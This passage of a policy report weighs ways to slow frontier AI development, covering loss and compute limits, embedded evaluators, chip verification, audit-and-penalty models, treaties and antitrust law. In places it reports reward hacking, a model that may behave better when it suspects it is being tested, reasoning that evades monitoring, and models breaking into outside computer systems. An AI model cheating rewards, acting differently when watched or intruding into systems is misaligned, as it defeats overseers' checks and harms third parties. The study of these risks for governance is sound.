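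Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures too. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most obvious is that it doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to GPT-4o and o3, which have almost the same loss but very different abilities.

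| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

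The second drawback is that developers could deliberately raise the measured loss. 机器之心 lists several ways to do it, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or training partly for some other objective. None of these has to harm the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model built never to use the letter Z. The model would give every Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual training objective was an evasion or an honest experiment. The firms in Green and Porter's cartel had no such control over the market price.

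Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to cheat. When Anthropic ran automated tests for misaligned behaviour on four current Claude models, those with stronger pretraining did better, with scores falling from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. It covers only four models, and the strongest was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the test. Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pretraining also carries a risk. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

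Larsen and colleagues share several of these worries but would still welcome the limit. They expect that a reasonable third party could compare developers on a common set of text, and that the developers could tighten the rules as they found loopholes. They worry more about what they call an overhang. If the limit covers only finished models, researchers will keep discovering better algorithms and storing them up. A developer that broke the limit, or anyone who stole the algorithms, could then improve very quickly.

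An overhang makes an agreement harder to keep the longer the agreement lasts. With the payoffs used at the start of the report, if stored-up algorithms raised the payoff from breaching alone from 5 to 9, the lowest δ that sustains restraint would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. Larsen and colleagues therefore propose limiting research on algorithms as well, which is much harder to observe than a training run.

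Mowshowitz had complained on 30 November that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but hadn't named one. Kaplan's answer is to keep loss as an early warning and add scores on a capability index after reinforcement learning, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research AI itself performs. A developer that moves its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning escapes the limit on loss but raises its capability score. To lower that score, it has to sell a worse product or lie to its auditors. But capability scores arrive late, when the model already exists and its developer may already be using it for research. Amodei has suggested a pause of some days between finishing a frontier model and using it for AI research, to give evaluators time to test it.

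### What computing power still reveals

Many earlier proposals would have limited the size of training runs, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act both apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. A treaty that banned larger runs could therefore barely affect one of the leading companies.

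Anthropic has urged legislators since June to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations. That would cover more of the important models, but also many unimportant ones. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 45 and 148 models would have exceeded 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 would have exceeded 10²⁵. Inspectors would have about twice as many models to check under the lower threshold. The number of developers to inspect would be smaller than the number of models, because one developer may release several models a year.

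Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A developer's total number of chips is therefore a better guide to its progress than the size of its largest training run, but it doesn't show what the chips are doing. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, which requires a rule for what work counts. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. Honest developers would lose some computing time under such a rule, but nobody would accuse them of a breach, so this kind of error does much less harm than a false alarm that triggers a punishment.

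Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power. It also reports how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its agents. Anthropic chose the definitions and produced the numbers, so outsiders need someone inside the company who can check them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

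METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has had the most access so far. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes work in the first half of the year with the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* that it cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR and three other organisations, which also publish independently. In its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI reserves the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays.

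METR's study of whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic shows what can be learned with limited access to a developer. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team worked on the study for 11 weeks between August and October. The team reviewed staffing figures, training computation, employee surveys and performance data on unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models.

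Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic faced the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe for states. Using a third party helped, because METR could report a conclusion without giving the underlying data to OpenAI.

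The evaluators also made Anthropic's own reports easier to judge. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version and called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version, which let people outside the company see how close the estimate was to 2.

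The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's scaling policy uses it. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company crosses a threshold when its models improve at twice their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so well-informed people can disagree in good faith about whether the company has reached 2. An agreement that punished developers for crossing such a line would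 produce many false alarms or miss many breaches.

### Whether anyone has broken a promise

Anthropic's policy uses the threshold to decide when further safety measures apply, so crossing it would not in itself break the policy. The best-documented failures of 2026 instead concern safety and containment. Several companies' models broke into outside computer systems, and Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months earlier. Reuters reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents. The Commission has not yet penalised either company for them.

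By early December, nobody had publicly identified a breach of a promise to develop AI more slowly, and nobody had faced a penalty for one. There had been little to breach, since Anthropic's six-week delay was the only specific promise of this kind and was less than a week old. An evaluator checking it would need to know when Anthropic had originally planned to start training and whether smaller preparatory runs count as a start.

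## Agreement designs for a few, dozens or thousands of developers

Anthropic can delay its own training run without anyone else's consent, but developers that agree to restrain development together have to decide who checks compliance and what happens to any that break the agreement.

### From a contract to a treaty

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it, and the others would stop work on similar models, until the models met agreed safety standards. The pauses could rest on public pressure alone, a contract with penalties, an auditor shared by all the developers, or a law. Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor was the most promising compromise and wanted pausing to become a legal duty eventually.

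They also saw why a contract might fail. Courts rarely force a company to do what it promised, so a developer could keep training and pay the penalty. The leading developer might falsely report a danger to hold back its rivals. More members would also mean more pauses. If each developer had a 5 percent chance of a failed test in a given year, six developers would face at least one pause in 26 percent of years, and forty would in 87 percent.

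*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is far stricter. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, since better algorithms would make dangerous work possible on smaller and smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues estimate that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview them and protect those who report breaches.

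Under this treaty, inspectors could be at a site within 24 hours of a credible suspicion. If a country or company moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go on to cyber operations and seizing or destroying hardware. All of these measures target the violator, but Scher and colleagues concede that leaders who feared a secret project might consider ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves, so the agreement could still collapse. They also acknowledge that governments don't yet have the will to sign, and propose building up to the treaty in stages.

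The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would rather start at home. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for American law:

- a temporary halt to improving frontier models
- minimum shares of computing power for serving customers (perhaps 70 percent) and for safety research that the company publishes (perhaps 25 percent)
- a ban on using any model for AI research until about nine months after its training ended
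- a cap on the risk each company may create, as judged by outside assessors

Auditors working inside the companies would check the computing shares. They wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, because companies would have to publish the code and results of that research, and few would publish work that helped their rivals. Lifland and colleagues consider the risk cap ideal, but it depends most on judgement, and they warn that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse it.

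The minimum shares leave at most 5 percent of a company's computing power for making models more capable. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a developer at full speed uses half, and that the speed of research grows with the square root of the computing power used for it. On those assumptions, the rule would slow progress to about a third of its former pace. But Gan also assumes that total computing power doubles every six months, so after about 20 months, 5 percent of the new total would equal half of the original total. Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares. The think tank IFP proposes a conditional version, in which companies move resources away from automated AI research only once that research crosses a threshold that signals severe risk.

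### What inspectors can check

All these designs need someone to know where the chips are and how they are being used. A 2025 United Nations brief, *Verification of frontier AI*, explains that computing power is a good thing to monitor because inspectors can measure it and few companies have enough of it for frontier work. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and divided the work into monitoring known chips, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

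Inspectors can monitor declared chips with visits, cameras, and measurements of power use and network traffic. They can also rerun part of a training job to see whether it matches what the developer reported. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that physical inspections are possible now but take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to check what enters and leaves a cluster without requiring both parties to trust the same processors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could check compliance with research limits by examining the code for permitted training runs and looking for new methods, though this works only on chips they already monitor.

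New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. After a sale, the owner can give inspectors a video tour, or a trusted server can time a chip's replies to estimate how far away it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends such checks for enforcing American export controls. Governments could test them there before relying on them in a treaty.

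Finding undeclared chips is the hardest part of verifying an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the data centres that house 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large ones. Most of the untraced chips probably have ordinary owners, but hundreds of thousands or more have no known owner. If violations come to require fewer chips, inspectors will have to search many more buildings for smaller facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to become impossible before monitoring or tracking does, and they expect enforcement to cost more as more actors become able to breach the agreement.

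### One agreement at three sizes

Suppose an inspectorate audits developers at random, each equally likely to be chosen. The inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured them for AI. One unit equals a developer's yearly gain from the agreement.

- A secret breach gains the developer *g* = 0.5.
- The chance of an audit in any year is *a* = 0.25.
- An audit of a cheat finds the breach with probability *r* = 0.8.
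- A developer found in breach pays a penalty *S*.

A breach doesn't pay if

*a* × *r* × *S* ≥ *g*

which requires a penalty of at least 2.5. Suppose audits also wrongly accuse 2 percent of the honest developers they examine. A breach then raises the chance of a penalty by slightly less, because an honest developer already runs some risk of one, and the minimum rises to 0.5/(0.25 × 0.78), or 2.56. A penalty of 3 leaves a small margin.

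As with the random audits described earlier, the number of developers, N, affects only the number of audits the inspectorate carries out, *a* × N. An honest developer is falsely accused once every 200 years on average. With a penalty of 3, it loses an average of 0.015 a year, or nothing if the developers share the fines among themselves.

The last column of the table shows an agreement that uses a mutual threat instead of the penalty. After any accusation, the members hold a lottery that may end the agreement for everyone, as in the earlier model of public alarms. The figures are for developers with a δ of 0.9.

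| Developers | Audits a year | False accusations a year | Total penalties on honest developers | Yearly value to each, targeted penalties | Yearly value to each, mutual threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.985 | 0.92 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.985 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 5 | 15 | 0.985 | restraint fails |

With six developers, the chance of at least one accusation in a year is 3 percent if everyone complies and 22 percent if one cheats, so an accusation is evidence of cheating. With a thousand developers, the chances are 99.3 and 99.5 percent, so the group would be reacting to the inspectorate's mistakes.

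The audits would also take a lot of work. METR's study of research at Anthropic took a small team 11 weeks. If every audit took that long, six developers would occupy one team for about a third of the year, forty would need two or three teams, and a thousand would need 55. The inspectorate could reduce this work by auditing less often and punishing more heavily. The largest penalty it could impose by excluding a developer with a δ of 0.9 from the agreement is 9, the value of the future that developer would lose. With that penalty, it could audit at a rate of about 7 percent, or 71 audits a year among a thousand developers. The average loss from false accusations would hardly change, but each false accusation would ruin an honest company.

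Heavy penalties also weaken the inspectorate's motivation. Suppose an audit costs it 1 and catching a cheat is worth 25 to it. Once it believes fewer than 5 percent of developers are cheating, audits are no longer worth their cost, so it cuts back until some developers start cheating again. Raising the penalty doesn't change the 5 percent, but fewer audits are then enough to keep cheating at that level. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties" and notes that people in laboratory experiments inspect less when punishments are harsher. An agreement should therefore fix the audit rate in advance and pay for the audits whether or not they find anything.

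| Design | 6 developers | 40 developers | 1,000 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to abandon the deal | Works | Loses over half the value | Fails |
| Shared auditor under contract | Works if all sign | Fragile | Impractical |
| Licences required by law | Work | Work | Work with random audits |
| Control of chips and cloud services | Useful against holdouts | Useful against holdouts | Needed to find the unlicensed |

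A shared auditor suits six developers because they can negotiate one contract and each can see whether the others have signed. Among forty developers, at least one will probably refuse to sign, or choose to break the contract and pay the penalty. A licence solves both problems because the law applies to companies that never agreed to it and the regulator can stop a violator from operating.

With a thousand developers, the regulator may not even know who they all are, so it is easier to start with their suppliers. If the developers rent their computing power from twenty cloud companies, inspectors can require those companies to identify large customers and cut off any that lose their licence. This works as long as the dangerous activity needs a lot of computing power and only the big suppliers can provide it.

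### Prizes, deadlines, holdouts and published weights

The example assumes that cheating gains a developer half a year's benefit. Suppose a secret training run also has a 5 percent chance of producing a decisive lead worth 100. The expected gain from a breach rises to 5.5, and even a penalty of 9 can't deter it at an audit rate of 25 percent. Auditing every developer every year would still deter it. If the chance of a decisive lead were 10 percent, no audit rate would deter it, and inspectors would have to stop the run before it finished.

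Auditing every developer annually would be cheap if there were only six, and the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI already come close to doing this. Auditing a thousand developers annually would take 220 teams, but probably only a few of them would have enough chips to win anything decisive. If inspectors audited the six largest every year and the other 994 at the old rate, they would carry out about 255 audits a year instead of 250. So the prize makes large groups much harder to police only if many members have a real chance of winning it.

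An audit must also find a breach while the others can still respond. Gan models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months. As this time shrinks, the countries have to spend more on monitoring to catch a breach in time. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

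Gan's inputs are illustrative, and the dates depend heavily on them. But the AI Futures Project's own international plan includes a five-year pause, longer than any of these figures. The model suggests that a long pause would have to limit the growth of computing power as well as its use, or become much cheaper to monitor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends judging agreements by how much the first country to defect would improve its chance of winning. By that standard, a pause gets worse every month if it lets both sides stockpile chips.

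Audits don't reach holdouts. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next developer might take a couple of years. To discourage countries from staying out, the MIRI team proposes that members refuse to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to nonmembers and ban imports of nonmembers' AI services. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly proposes that only countries with certified regulation of frontier AI may import advanced chips.

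Denying chips can be a stronger penalty than a fine because it takes away the hardware needed to break the agreement. It works best against countries that have few chips, since old chips wear out and nobody outside the existing supply chain can easily replace them. It would do little against China or the United States, which is why MIRI's plan needs both as founders. MIRI worries about researchers moving to countries outside the agreement, so its plan would make it illegal for members' citizens to do banned research anywhere. That may be hard to enforce in a country that welcomes these researchers.

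The audit model fails most clearly when developers publish model weights. The 2023 scheme required developers to withdraw dangerous models, which is impossible once strangers have copies, so Alaga and Schuett asked participants not to publish frontier models at all. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a few chips isn't on any list of developers, so their chance of being audited is zero whatever the official rate. Controls on chips and cloud services could still limit how far people retrain such a model, but not ordinary use on small machines. An agreement therefore has to apply before publication, when there are perhaps ten companies to watch instead of thousands of users. Publication is impossible to hide, so the difficulty is setting a penalty that deters it.

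### When competition law treats restraint as a conspiracy

The contract that suits six developers may be illegal in the United States, where the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most deals between competitors, but they treat agreements to limit output as illegal whatever the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could put a joint pause in that category. Safety might not be a defence, because the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition endangered the public in a case about engineers who had banned competitive bidding.

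Felstead sees little legal risk if each developer decides to pause on its own, and considers separate contracts with a shared auditor easier to defend than a collective agreement. But the commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating that make a pause likely to last are also evidence of an unlawful agreement. Lysine producers faced the same problem when they wrote down quotas and compensated one another. Alaga and Schuett add that developers should avoid retaliating against companies that stay out, which removes one of the main tools against them.

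Four people who pay for chatbots have already brought such a case. On 18 September, they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, over an alleged agreement to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements instead of leaked documents. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a government waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs present this as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead, and they seek triple damages. They do not object to companies slowing down individually (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), but that is the option least likely to last.

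The government could remove the antitrust obstacle, but has shown little interest in doing so. Senators did secure a narrow exemption in the draft defence bill earlier in the year (Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But in September the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the request "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline. Outside the government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao (2026)) calls the request a ruse.

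Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also oppose an exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the competition agencies on what safety cooperation they allow. Companies can already ask the agencies to review a plan in advance, but an article in Just Security points out that these reviews often take months, which may be too slow for an urgent pause. Felstead's earlier article in Lawfare suggests copying the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

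A law requiring developers to stop at a given threshold would largely avoid the competition-law problem, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Competition law is therefore mainly an obstacle to private agreements, which suit small groups, and does little to hinder licensing, the design that also works for large groups.

### The cost of keeping the number small

Licensing only a few companies reduces the competition they face and gives whoever grants the licences power over them. Ferguson objected that the AI companies were asking for "barriers to entry" that would protect them from challengers. Restraint could also leave the licensed companies with models that nobody else may build.

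Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could help an authoritarian government, because it centralises AI hardware and tracks researchers. They argue that an unrestrained race is worse because it might give one to ten people control of superintelligence, whereas the treaty would prevent anyone from building it for now. This is a reasonable defence of a universal ban, but a weaker one of licensing, which lets a few companies continue. It also leaves open who controls the inspectors. The treaty's executive council would begin with only the United States and China, and its members could add other powerful states later.

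Lifland and colleagues' minimum shares would spread some of the benefits. A company that must use 70 percent of its computing power for customers has less left for private projects, and publishing its safety research helps competitors. Neither rule limits the number of companies.

The worked example also gives little reason to limit the number of developers. Reducing forty licensed developers to six would mean 8.5 fewer audits a year, but it wouldn't make any of the remaining six more likely to comply. The best argument for a small number is that every extra developer raises the risk that one breaches despite the penalties, which matters most if a single breach would be decisive.

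Even a system open to everyone could end up with only a few companies if each had to pay for its own audits. An 11-week inspection is a trivial expense for OpenAI but might bankrupt a start-up. A regulator could avoid this by funding the audits from a charge on computing power, so that the largest developers paid most of the bill.
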